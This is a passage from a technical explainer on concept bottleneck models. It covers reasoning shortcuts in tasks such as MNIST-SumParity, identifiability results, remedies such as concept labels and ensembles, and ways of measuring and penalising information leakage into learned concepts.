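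- If it reverses parity, 0 and 2 both become 1, and 1 becomes 0 or 2. This gives two more.

Of these six extractors, one is correct and five are shortcuts.

### Shortcuts when the model also learns the rule

An ordinary concept bottleneck model has to learn its inference layer as well as its concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues describe such a model by two maps. The first, $\alpha$, takes the true concepts $g$ of an input to the concepts the model predicts, averaged over all inputs with those true concepts. The second, $\beta$, takes predicted concepts $c$ to a label. Ideally, $\alpha$ is the identity map and $\beta$ is the true rule $\beta^*$.

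In this notation, a model has the intended semantics described in the first section if there are a reordering $P$ of the concepts and an invertible relabelling $\psi$ of each concept's values such that

$$\alpha(g) = \psi(P g), \qquad \beta(c) = \beta^*\big(P^{-1}\psi^{-1}(c)\big).$$

A model that fits the labels perfectly without meeting this condition is a joint reasoning shortcut. It can have the wrong concepts, the wrong rule or both.

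The number of deterministic joint shortcuts, in which each combination of true concepts always leads to the same predicted concepts and these to a single label, is

$$\sum_{(\alpha,\beta)} \mathbb 1\big[\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big] \;-\; C.$$

The sum counts all pairs that fit the labels, and $C$ is the number of pairs with the intended semantics.

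In the three-digit task, $\beta$ is a table with nine entries, one for each pair of predicted digits. If the extractor gave an even and an odd digit the same value, no table could produce the right labels, so only two cases remain.

- The extractor gives 0 and 2 the same value and 1 a different one. There are six ways to do this. The model then uses only four entries of the table, and the other five can be anything, which allows $2^5 = 32$ tables per extractor and 192 pairs in total.
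- The extractor gives each digit a value of its own. There are again six ways, and the labels now determine the whole table. All six pairs have the intended semantics.

The task therefore has 192 joint shortcuts, compared with five when the rule is fixed. Bortolotti and colleagues obtained 384 and 11 with counting software. These figures match the hand count if we count every solution twice, once for each order of the two concepts, which gives $2 \times 192 = 384$ and $2 \times 6 - 1 = 11$.

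Their main text reports 64 shortcuts and about 100,000 joint shortcuts for the digits 0 to 4, but this range is probably a slip for 0 to 3. For 0 to 3, the same calculation gives 64 solutions for the fixed rule, including the correct one, and 110,592 joint shortcuts. For 0 to 4, it gives 359 solutions and about 116 million joint shortcuts, which fits the next row of their table.

The gap between the two counts also makes learned rules look worse than they are. Most joint shortcuts differ from one another only in table entries that the model never uses, as with the 32 tables above. When Bortolotti and colleagues counted each set of duplicates once, they found about 127 joint shortcuts compared with 63 ordinary ones for four digits, and 4.2 million compared with 262,000 for eight digits.

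### When labels do determine the concepts

If the label is the sum itself rather than its parity, the shortcuts disappear. If the extractor gave two different digits $i$ and $k$ the same value, the rule would give the same output for the pairs $(i, i)$ and $(k, k)$, although their sums, $2i$ and $2k$, differ. Each digit must therefore have its own value, and the labels determine the rest of the table.

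This argument holds only if the extractor processes the two images separately. An extractor that takes both as input could output (2, 2) for images of a 1 and a 3, and the sum would still be 4.

The same weakness affects every task with two or more concepts if nothing restricts the extractor or the rule. Suppose the concepts are "heart enlarged" and "fluid in the lungs". A model could replace the second with "exactly one of the two findings is present". This loses no information, so a flexible rule can recover the original concepts and predict every label correctly. But the second concept now depends on the heart. The mixed variables $h + l$ and $h - l$ caused the same problem for continuous concepts. The count can reach zero only with some restriction, such as separate processing, concept labels or a simple rule. Bortolotti and colleagues cite concurrent work in which Goyal and colleagues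 prove that a concept bottleneck model with a sparsity penalty can recover the intended concepts.

A count of deterministic shortcuts leaves out models that hedge, for instance by giving a 60% probability to one digit and 40% to another. The identifiability theorem of Bortolotti and colleagues covers these too. It assumes that the image determines the true concepts and that the true concepts determine the label. It also requires an inference layer $\omega$ with a property called extremality. Let $c$ and $c'$ be two concept combinations with different most likely labels, and write $\mathbb 1_c$ for complete certainty about $c$. For every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

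$$\max_y \omega\big(\lambda \mathbb 1_c + (1-\lambda)\mathbb 1_{c'}\big)_y \;<\; \max\Big(\max_y \omega(\mathbb 1_c)_y,\ \max_y \omega(\mathbb 1_{c'})_y\Big).$$

Uncertainty between concepts that imply different labels must lower the model's confidence in the label. A layer based on probabilistic logic has this property. If it receives (3, 4) with probability 0.6 and (3, 5) with probability 0.4, it gives the sum 7 a probability of 0.6. A layer that keeps the most likely combination and ignores the rest would give 7 a probability of 1, so the model could be unsure about the digits without losing confidence in the sum.

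If a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, then every model that has an extremal inference layer and reaches the maximum likelihood has the intended semantics.

1. Since the image determines the label, a model with maximum likelihood gives the correct label a probability of 1 for practically every training image.
2. Suppose $\alpha$ is not deterministic. It is then a weighted average of deterministic maps. Take the case of two maps, $a'$ and $a''$. Because there are no deterministic shortcuts, only one of them, say $a'$, fits the labels under the learned rule. For some true concepts $g$, $a''$ leads to the wrong label.
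3. The average can arise in two ways. The extractor may output $a'(g)$ for some images with these concepts and $a''(g)$ for others, and the second group then gets the wrong label. Or it may divide its probability between $a'(g)$ and $a''(g)$ for a single image, and extremality then pushes the probability of the best label below 1. Both contradict step 1.

The preprint of February 2025 stated extremality with "less than or equal to". The final version has the strict inequality, which step 3 needs.

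### What models learn in practice

Bortolotti and colleagues trained several models on three tasks, using only the task labels. In MNIST-Add, which has no shortcuts, the model predicts the sum of two digits. In MNIST-SumParity, it predicts whether the sum is odd. In Clevr, it sorts computer-generated scenes of two to four simple objects into three classes defined by logical rules. One class, for example, requires a large cube and a large cylinder. In all three tasks, the models processed each digit or object separately.

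DeepProbLog received the correct rule, while the other models had to learn it. Deep Symbolic Learning learns its rule as a table. The study's concept bottleneck model had no concept labels. The table below gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. Before scoring the concepts, the researchers matched the learned values to the true ones as well as possible. To score the rule, they fed the true concepts into the learned rule. Collapse rises when a model uses fewer concept values than it should.

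| Task | Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse | Rule F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add | DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | given |
| | Concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| | Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-SumParity | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 | given |
| | Concept bottleneck | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| | Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
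| | SENN | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| Clevr | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.57 | given |
| | Concept bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

The results for Deep Symbolic Learning on MNIST-SumParity match what the parity shortcut would produce. A model that uses two of ten values has a collapse of $1 - 2/10 = 0.80$. When its two values are matched to digits as well as possible, one even and one odd digit each have a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.2, which gives an F1 of 0.33. The other eight digits score 0, so the average F1 is 0.07. The model thus learned the simplest of the many available shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to a general bias of neural networks towards simple solutions.

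Giving DeepProbLog the rule helped on MNIST-SumParity, but its concept F1 was still below 0.5. On Clevr, the rule score of 0.01 comes from 100 randomly chosen combinations of concepts, because there are far too many to test. Concept scores were also low on a driving dataset with real images.

MNIST-Add shows that the theorem can hold in practice, but the result depended on a small extra term in the training objective. This term encourages the concept bottleneck model in the table to use all concept values. Without it, the label F1 was still 0.98, but the concept F1 fell to 0.74 and the rule F1 to 0.37. The average negative log-likelihood rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so training had stopped short of the optimum that the theorem describes.

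Another experiment tested the model on a kind of input missing from its training data. The training pairs contained two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. The test pairs contained an even digit followed by an odd one. On the training pairs, a model can reduce each digit to its parity (0 for even, 1 for odd) and subtract the second from the first, which gives the correct labels of 0, 0 and 1. On the test pairs, this gives −1, which is not a valid label. The researchers trained the concept bottleneck model with and without concept labels, and with and without examples of the rule, each consisting of the true digits and the correct answer.

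| Concept labels | Examples of the rule | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None | All | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All | None | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| All | All | 0.97 | 0.97 |

An F1 of 0.01 is far worse than guessing, so the model gave the wrong answer for nearly every new pair. Concept labels alone didn't solve the problem, because the task labels contain no information about how to combine an even digit with a following odd one. With both kinds of supervision the predictions were good, but the rule F1 on the new pairs was still only 0.69 and varied widely between the five training runs.

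### What each remedy can and cannot do

The three-digit task shows how much some common remedies can help in principle. The table gives the number of extractors that fit every label despite having wrong concepts.

| Added information | Rule fixed | Rule learned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 |
| Concept labels for every 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Concept labels for every 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect reconstruction of each digit from its concept | 1 | 0 |
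| The sum as a second task | 0 | 0 |

When the rule is fixed, perfect reconstruction does not rule out an extractor that swaps 0 and 2. The swap is an error because the rule gives each value a meaning. When the rule is learned, the values have no names yet, and an expert who names them later can undo the swap.

**Concept labels** were the only remedy that improved the concepts, the rule and the collapse in the tests on MNIST-SumParity. A few labels may do nothing, however. On the version with missing pairs, a concept bottleneck model with labels for two of the ten digits had a concept F1 of 0.07, no better than without labels. The researchers added labels in a fixed order that starts with 3 and 4. A model that reports every odd digit as 3 and every even digit as 4 agrees with all of these labels and still uses the parity shortcut. Labels for all concepts determine $\alpha$ but not always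 $\beta$. If an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs always occur together in the training data, the rule can use either one. (Concept labels can also lead to leakage, the subject of the next section.)

**Examples of the rule** can at best reduce the problem of learning the concepts and the rule together to the problem of learning the concepts with the rule fixed. They helped little on the parity task, which is unsurprising because that task has many shortcuts even under the correct rule.

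Several tasks that share the same concepts restrict the extractor more than a single task does. With fixed rules, enough different tasks can determine the concepts. With learned rules, Bortolotti and colleagues show that even unlimited tasks only force the extractor to give each combination of concepts its own code. For two digits, there are $100!$ ways to assign the codes, and only $2 \times (10!)^2$ of them have the intended semantics. Processing the digits separately, or some other restriction, has to exclude the rest.

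**Reconstruction** trains a decoder to reproduce the image from the concepts, so that the extractor cannot merge digits that look different. Marconato and Teso (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, discussed the limits of this approach and of concept labels for models with fixed rules. In theory, reconstruction should work for the parity task with a learned rule, but in the experiments it improved neither the concepts nor the rule. This is probably because the decoder also received style variables, which are meant to encode handwriting but can also encode the digit's identity. The theoretical guarantee requires a clean separation of concepts from style, which the training objective did not enforce.

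Entropy maximization rewards a model for using all concept values equally often. But a model can do this and still mix up the digits, for example by assigning half of the 0s and half of the 2s to each of two values. In tests on MNIST-SumParity, entropy maximization did not improve the concept or rule scores.

**Contrastive learning** trains the extractor to give the same output for an image and for cropped, recoloured or blurred copies of it, and different outputs for different images. It reduced collapse considerably but did not change the concept and rule scores, even when combined with reconstruction and entropy maximization. A model can have low collapse and still learn the wrong concepts. On MNIST-SumParity, SENN (the self-explaining network from the section on CLAP) had a collapse of 0.01 and a concept F1 of 0.49, so it used nearly all the values, but many of them did not stand for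 a single digit.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, concludes that many remedies for ordinary shortcuts do not work for joint ones, and that concept labels and additional tasks help but do not rule out all joint shortcuts.

### Finding shortcuts before training

If the rules are known, a designer can look for shortcuts without training a model. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the search as a constraint problem and tests whether exactly one assignment of concepts satisfies all the rules. In its main example, four kinds of image should have the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. The training data show only that the first and fourth values add up to 3, as do the second and third. Swapping the second and third values changes neither sum. If each value may occur only once, eight assignments fit. If the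 data also showed that two images of the first kind add up to 0 and two of the second kind add up to 2, only the intended assignment would fit.

The paper traces shortcuts to symmetries like this exchange. These symmetries arise easily when the rules fall into groups that share no concepts, because one can then change the values in one group without affecting the others. Connecting the groups does not always prevent shortcuts. For example, if the rules involved only differences modulo 4, one could add 1 to every value, with 3 becoming 0, and still satisfy every rule.

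Checking a large system this way can take a lot of computation. Deciding whether a set of rules has no shortcuts is coNP-complete, which means no known algorithm is fast in all cases, and finding the smallest set of additional rules that removes all shortcuts is NP-hard. The method also requires the rules in advance, so it does not apply directly to a model that learns them.

*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) builds on Takemura, Inoue and Nishino's algebraic version of this approach. If a symmetry of the rules turns one shortcut into another, the two are the same failure under different names, so a designer can deal with them together. The paper also examines when rules that have symmetries still determine the concepts, a question the earlier work left open.

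Designers may also have knowledge about the concepts that is usually true but too uncertain to impose as a strict rule. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) turns such knowledge into a prior over the hidden concepts and includes it in the training objective, so that training favours the more plausible combinations of concepts among those that explain the label. This can help only if the correct concepts are more plausible under the prior than the shortcut. In the parity task, a prior that all ten digits are equally common would penalise a model that reports only two values, but not one that swaps 3 and 7.

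### Reporting which concepts are uncertain

When no remedy removes the shortcuts, a model can at least show which concepts the labels don't determine. BEARS, a 2024 method for models with a fixed rule, does this by training an ensemble of extractors that all fit the labels and averaging their concept predictions. The extractors should agree on any concept the data determine. They can disagree on the others, in which case the average spreads its probability over several values.

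An ideal ensemble for the three-digit task with a fixed rule would contain all six solutions. For an image of a 0, two extractors output 0, two output 1 and two output 2, so each value gets a probability of one third. For an image of a 1, four of the six output 1, so that value gets a probability of two thirds. The ensemble can still predict the label with certainty, provided that it applies the rule to each extractor's concepts before averaging. A doctor would see a confident diagnosis next to uncertain concepts, and would know not to rely on the concepts as an explanation.

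A real ensemble contains only a few of the possible solutions. If all its members learn the same shortcut, they agree on the wrong concepts and the ensemble shows no uncertainty about them. This is a serious risk because training favors simple solutions, so the extractors have to be trained to differ from one another.

Bortolotti and colleagues adapted BEARS to learned rules. The first member of the ensemble learns both the concepts and the rule, and the others keep that rule and learn new concept extractors. The ensemble can therefore show uncertainty about the concepts given that rule, but not about the rule itself. On MNIST-SumParity, it had a concept F1 of 0.30 and a collapse of 0.22, compared with 0.07 and 0.80 for a similar model without the ensemble. On MNIST-Add, where there are no shortcuts to report, its label F1 was only 0.76, compared with 0.91 for the single model. The main purpose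 of BEARS is to give accurate concept probabilities, but the researchers did not measure whether these were accurate.

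## How extra information leaks into labelled concepts

Concept labels rule out the parity shortcut, because an extractor that outputs 1 for a 7 no longer fits the training data. The doctor can also use the labels to see which variable is which. But most concept bottleneck models give each concept a score between 0 and 1, and a yes-or-no label mainly controls which side of 0.5 the score falls on. For an enlarged heart, 0.93 and 0.88 both mean "yes". If the score tends to be 0.93 in patients with a disease and 0.88 in patients without it, the rest of the model can use the difference to make the diagnosis, while the doctor sees only "heart enlarged". Researchers use the term leakage when a learned concept contains information beyond the concept it is named for.

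### A third finding hidden in two scores

Suppose experts have labelled two findings, an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, but not a third, a raised diaphragm. The three findings are independent, each occurs in half the patients, and a patient has the disease if at least two are present.

A predictor that knows only the true heart and fluid labels can be right for 75% of patients. If both findings are present or both are absent, the diaphragm makes no difference. Otherwise the diagnosis depends on the diaphragm alone, and the predictor has to guess. Now suppose a bottleneck model gives both labelled findings the following scores:

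| | Diaphragm raised | Diaphragm normal |
|---|---|---|
| Finding present | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Finding absent | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. The model diagnoses the disease whenever the two scores add up to more than 1. For a patient with an enlarged heart and no fluid, the sum is 0.93 + 0.12 = 1.05 if the diaphragm is raised and 0.88 + 0.07 = 0.95 if it is normal. With both findings the sum is at least 1.76, and with neither it is at most 0.24. The diagnosis is therefore correct for every patient, although the explanation doesn't include the diaphragm.

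The problem appears during a concept intervention, in which someone replaces a predicted concept value by hand and recomputes the prediction. The patient with scores of 0.88 and 0.07 does not have the disease. If the doctor agrees that the heart is enlarged and sets that score to 1, the sum rises to 1.07 and the model wrongly diagnoses the disease. If the doctor confirms both findings for every patient, accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, even though every concept prediction was correct.

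### Three ways to train a bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues described three training schemes in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Let $g$ predict the concepts from the image, with loss $L_C$, and let $f$ predict the label from the concepts, with loss $L_Y$.

- Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels and $f$ to the true concepts.
- Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way, then fits $f$ to the concepts that $g$ predicts.
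- Joint training fits both at once by minimizing $L_Y + \lambda L_C$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept labels.

They compared the schemes on the knee X-rays from the first section, with ten graded findings such as bone spurs, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. For the knees, the table gives the root mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 3.

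| Training | Knee grade error | Knee concept error | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | – | 17.5% | – |

Replacing just two knee concepts with their true values reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independent model was the most accurate, although joint training had looked like the best compromise without interventions. The independent model's second part had learned from true concepts, whereas those of the other two models had adapted to predicted ones. When Koh and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.01 in the joint knee model, replacing its predicted concepts with true values made its predictions slightly worse.

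### The first demonstrations

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested the knee models with one concept at a time. If the bottleneck works, a model with one concept should do about as well as a predictor that receives the true value of that concept. For the tenth concept, the predictor given the true value had an error of 0.80, while the joint model had an error of 0.44. The joint model's error with all ten concepts was 0.42, so one variable trained to represent one finding carried nearly as much useful information as ten.

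The researchers concluded that joint training was the main problem and that only independent training might meet the original aims. But for nine of the ten concepts, their sequential models also had a lower error than the true concept, up to 0.09 lower, although $g$ was trained without the knee grades.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed more directly that leakage does not need joint training in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They removed all 4s and 5s from MNIST and trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct answer was always "no". They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. It was right for 69% of the test images, whereas true concept labels would allow only 50%.

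The scores helped because each depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between "yes" and "no", and this distance varies with the digit's shape. The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the direction in which the images vary most, and that direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy.

Another of their experiments used the same rule as the hospital example: the label is "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts are present. A predictor given the true labels for two concepts had an AUC of 0.875 (the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case). A joint model with the same two concepts reached 0.999. Each of its concept scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Such a moderate AUC does not rule out complete leakage, because ranking patients by heart score in the hospital example also gives an AUC of 0.75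 for the diaphragm, even though the four possible scores reveal the diaphragm concept with certainty.

Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled variable to the model to capture the missing concept, but the variable did not consistently learn it, and the labelled scores still leaked extra information. Removing correlations between the concept representations also failed to prevent leakage, because uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other.

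Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes the difference between 0.93 and 0.88. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts reveal nothing about the label, so accuracy should be about 50%. Soft scores gave high accuracy, and rounding brought it down to nearly 50%. Rounding doesn't remove all extra information, though, because ten yes-or-no answers can still distinguish up to 1,024 kinds of image. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can describe simple images surprisingly well.

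### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information. $I(a; b)$ is the number of bits that $a$ reveals about $b$ on average, and the entropy $H(b)$ is the number needed to know $b$ completely. Let $c_i$ be the label of concept $i$, $\hat c_i$ its learned score and $y$ the task label. The concepts-task leakage of concept $i$ is

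$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{\big|\,I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)\,\big|}{H(y)}.$$

For pairs of concepts, they first divide the mutual information by the geometric mean of the two entropies, which gives $J(a, b) = I(a; b)/\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}$. The interconcept leakage between concepts $i$ and $j$ is then

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \big|\,J(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - J(c_i, c_j)\,\big|.$$

A model's CTL and ICL are averages over its concepts.

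In the hospital example, the true heart label provides 0.19 bits of information about the disease. The heart score encodes both heart and diaphragm, which together determine the diagnosis for half of the patients, so it provides 0.5 bits. Since $H(y)$ is 1 bit, CTL is 0.31. The true heart and fluid labels are independent, but their scores share 1 bit of information because both encode the diaphragm. Each score has an entropy of 2 bits, so ICL is 0.5, although neither score provides any information about the other concept's label.

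An older measure, the oracle impurity score (OIS), would miss this. Computing it involves training small networks to predict each true concept from each learned score, then comparing the results with predictions from the true concepts. The heart score contains no information about fluid, so the OIS of the ideal calculation is zero.

Because CTL uses an absolute value, it is also positive for a score that has lost information about the disease. A heart score of pure noise would have a CTL of 0.19, so CTL is meaningful only when concept accuracy is also high.

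Parisini and colleagues tested the measures on three families of synthetic data. Two models trained on images of simple 3D scenes, one with $\lambda = 0.1$ and the other with $\lambda = 0.01$, both had perfect concept and label accuracy. Replacing all the concepts with their true values did not reduce the first model's accuracy but reduced the second's by 67 percentage points. CTL and ICL distinguished the two models, but the uncertainty in the OIS was too large to draw a conclusion.

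Across six datasets, CTL's correlation with the accuracy lost in interventions ranged from 0.55 to 0.84 and was higher than the OIS's on every dataset. ICL was less reliable. Its correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 and were lower than the OIS's on three datasets. For models with independent training and rounded concepts, CTL and ICL were compatible with zero, while the OIS was clearly positive.

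The experiments also suggest several causes of leakage. Putting a low weight on the concept labels increases it, as does passing on logits, which are the model's scores before it converts them to values between 0 and 1. Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in all nine comparisons. When the true rule was nonlinear, a linear inference layer increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons, presumably because the concepts had to supply what the layer could not compute. This is a problem for designers, who choose linear layers to make the model easier to read. A higher $\lambda$ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and values above about 10 could disrupt training.

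Concept embedding models leaked at every setting. They represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number, and a vector can hold far more information than a yes-or-no concept needs. Patients' vectors clustered by label as well as by concept, and stronger concept supervision increased the information each vector contained about other concepts.

### Distributions over concepts

A score of 0.88 can also mean that the image is ambiguous. Probabilistic concept bottleneck models (ProbCBMs, 2023) therefore predict a distribution for each concept. Stochastic concept bottleneck models (SCBMs, 2024) model how the concepts depend on each other. If heart size and lung fluid usually occur together, correcting one can then change the prediction for the other.

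Neither idea directly prevents leakage. A network can encode the diaphragm in the mean or spread of a distribution just as it can in a single score. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) compared a ProbCBM with an ordinary joint model on the bird images. The ProbCBM had an OIS of 4.30 and the ordinary model 4.69 (lower is better). When the researchers removed a random half of the concepts, the ProbCBM scored slightly worse, 13.81 against 12.97. Its species accuracy was 71.8%, one percentage point higher than the ordinary model's.

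### Deriving a penalty for extra information

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training objective requires each variable to contain its concept but allows it to contain other information too. Their Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model adds the requirement that the variable contain only its concept. If $Z_j$ is the learned variable for concept $C_j$, the extra information is $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, which is what $Z_j$ reveals about the image $X$ once $C_j$ is known.

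1. The encoder receives only the image, so $p(z_j \mid x, c_j) = p(z_j \mid x)$. By the definition of conditional mutual information,

$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x,c_j)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,p(z_j \mid c_j)\big)\Big].$$

2. There is no formula for $p(z_j \mid c_j)$, which averages the encoder's output over all images with the same concept label. The method replaces it with a simple distribution $q(z_j \mid c_j)$. Multiplying and dividing by $p(z_j \mid c_j)$ inside the logarithm gives

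$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\big)\Big] = I(Z_j; X \mid C_j) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_j \mid c_j)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\big)\Big].$$

The last term is never negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound on the extra information.

3. If both distributions on the left are Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, and their means are $f_j(x)$ and $m(c_j)$, the KL divergence is

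$$\frac{\big(f_j(x) - m(c_j)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Training multiplies this term by a factor $\gamma$ and adds it to the usual losses for the label and the concepts. For a yes-or-no concept, the target $m(c_j)$ is 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", and $\sigma$ is 1. Suppose the encoder also encodes the diaphragm's position in the heart variable, using 3.3 for an enlarged heart with a raised diaphragm and 2.7 for one with a normal diaphragm. The penalty is $0.3^2/2 = 0.045$ nats, or 0.065 bits, so the heart variable can reveal at most 0.065 bits about the diaphragm. The random noise in $z_j$ hides most of the difference between 3.3 and 2.7.

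The penalty has the same form as the KL term of an iVAE, with the concept label as the auxiliary variable. But the model has no decoder, so the iVAE theorem does not apply to it.

Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by withholding some known properties of the images and testing how much the learned variables reduced uncertainty about those properties beyond what the concept labels reveal. MPI3D contains the simple objects used to test CLAP, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and CUB is the bird dataset.

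| | Ordinary | Stochastic | Minimal, low $\gamma$ | Minimal, high $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D: leakage | 28.1% | 24.3% | 10.7% | 0.0% |
| MPI3D: label accuracy | 99.9% | 24.2% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10: leakage | 18.5% | 18.3% | 18.0% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10: label accuracy | 73.8% | 62.3% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| CUB: leakage | 3.8% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| CUB: label accuracy | 77.6% | 73.5% | 78.3% | 73.5% |

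On MPI3D, the penalty removed the measured leakage and most of the accuracy, so the ordinary model's 99.9% accuracy must have come largely from information outside the labelled concepts. On CIFAR-10, the same method removed only about one twentieth of the leakage. The researchers acknowledge that removing all leakage remains difficult on varied images.

The stochastic model limits information later, between the learned variables and the label. Its variables therefore still leaked on MPI3D, but most of the extra information could not affect its label predictions.

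Concept accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CUB changed by at most half a percentage point compared with the ordinary model. On these datasets, the ordinary model sometimes made more errors as the researchers corrected more concepts. Minimal models with a low or medium $\gamma$ benefited most from corrections, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. On a dataset of animal photographs with little leakage to begin with, all the methods responded about equally to corrections.

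### Compressing the whole concept layer

Galliamov and colleagues use a broader penalty. With $Z$ for the features before the concept layer and $\hat C$ for the learned concepts, they maximize

$$I(Z; \hat C) + I(\hat C; Y) - \beta\, I(X; \hat C).$$

Because the learned concepts depend only on the image, the chain rule for mutual information splits the last quantity into two parts:

$$I(X; \hat C) = I(C; \hat C) + I(X; \hat C \mid C).$$

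The first part is the information a concept should contain, and the second is the leakage. Almudévar and colleagues penalize only the leakage, whereas this objective penalizes both parts and relies on the other terms to preserve the first.

The researchers tested two versions. One estimates $I(X; \hat C)$ from samples. The other replaces it with a bound, using the fact that the concepts cannot contain more information about the image than about the features that produced them. This gives

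$$I(Z; \hat C) - \beta\, I(X; \hat C) \;\ge\; (1 - \beta)\, I(Z; \hat C).$$

The right-hand side has no separate penalty for leakage. Setting $\beta$ below 1 only reduces the weight of a term that the objective already rewards.

Both versions still improved the results of a joint model with soft scores on the bird images. Species accuracy rose from 70.8% to about 72.7%, and the OIS fell from 4.69 to 2.0. Average species accuracy over a series of interventions rose from 54% to about 65%. With ten times as much training, the accuracy gain over the ordinary model shrank to between 1.1 and 1.5 percentage points. On the animal photographs the effect on accuracy was mixed.

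There are reasons to doubt that reduced leakage explains the gains. An independent model with rounded concepts had an OIS of 3.77, far above the 2.0 of the new soft models, although rounding leaves much less room for extra information. This supports Parisini and colleagues' criticism of the OIS. The new models also add random noise to the concept scores, and noise alone can limit leakage. Varying $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.9 changed species accuracy on the bird images by less than one percentage point, and the ordinary models compressed the image more than the new ones did.

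### What the labels identify

With unlimited data and independent training, concept labels determine the score. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no concepts, is smallest when the score equals $P(c_j = 1 \mid x)$, the probability of the concept given the image. Any two models that reach this minimum therefore give the same score to every image of the kind found in the training data.

The score can be unique in this sense and still leak information. Suppose one scanner produces sharp images and another produces blurred ones. For two patients with enlarged hearts, the correct probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.88, and the difference reveals which scanner was used. ProbCBMs and SCBMs represent such uncertainty more fully, but this does not guarantee identifiability. Under joint training, the score is no longer even unique. In the hospital example, a model could swap the scores for a raised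 and a normal diaphragm without changing the concept loss, and a flexible inference layer could still recover the diagnosis.

The minimal model comes closer to a guarantee. If its penalty reaches zero for every training image, each variable's distribution depends only on its concept label. This requires the image to determine the concept and the network to learn it perfectly, but the CIFAR-10 results do not suggest that these conditions hold. Galliamov and colleagues prove a bound on their method's error on new data, but it does not concern the meaning of the concepts.

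Labels also do not determine which part of an image a concept score responds to. If every enlarged heart in the training data came from one scanner, a network could recognize the scanner instead. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped the pixels that influenced the concept "wing pattern", and the maps covered the entire bird under both joint and independent training. They caution that such maps may be unreliable for these models. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) found in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* that concept accuracy is also a poor guide to how a network organizes the features behind each concept. On the bird images, a concept embedding model had slightly higher concept accuracy than an ordinary one (91.5% against 90.8%) but spread the features relevant to each concept over more groups. These figures come from single training runs.

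GlanceNets, which Marconato, Passerini and Teso introduced in 2022, combine concept labels with a VAE. Because a VAE has a decoder, the iVAE theorem can apply if its other conditions hold. If each label changes the mean and variance of its own latent and no other, the theorem needs two independent differences per latent. A yes-or-no label supplies only one, so the theorem does not cover this case, however many patients are in the data. Labels with three grades, such as "normal", "mild" and "severe", can supply two. If the latents are also independent given the labels and the decoder is one-to-one, the labelled latents are identifiable up to order, unit, sign and zero point.

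Such a latent would measure heart shape on a continuous scale, in more detail than the label. If the extra detail helps to predict the disease, it counts as leakage under CTL, and the penalty in the minimal model would remove it. A doctor might want to keep it because it describes the heart.

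## Recovering concepts from a network that is already trained

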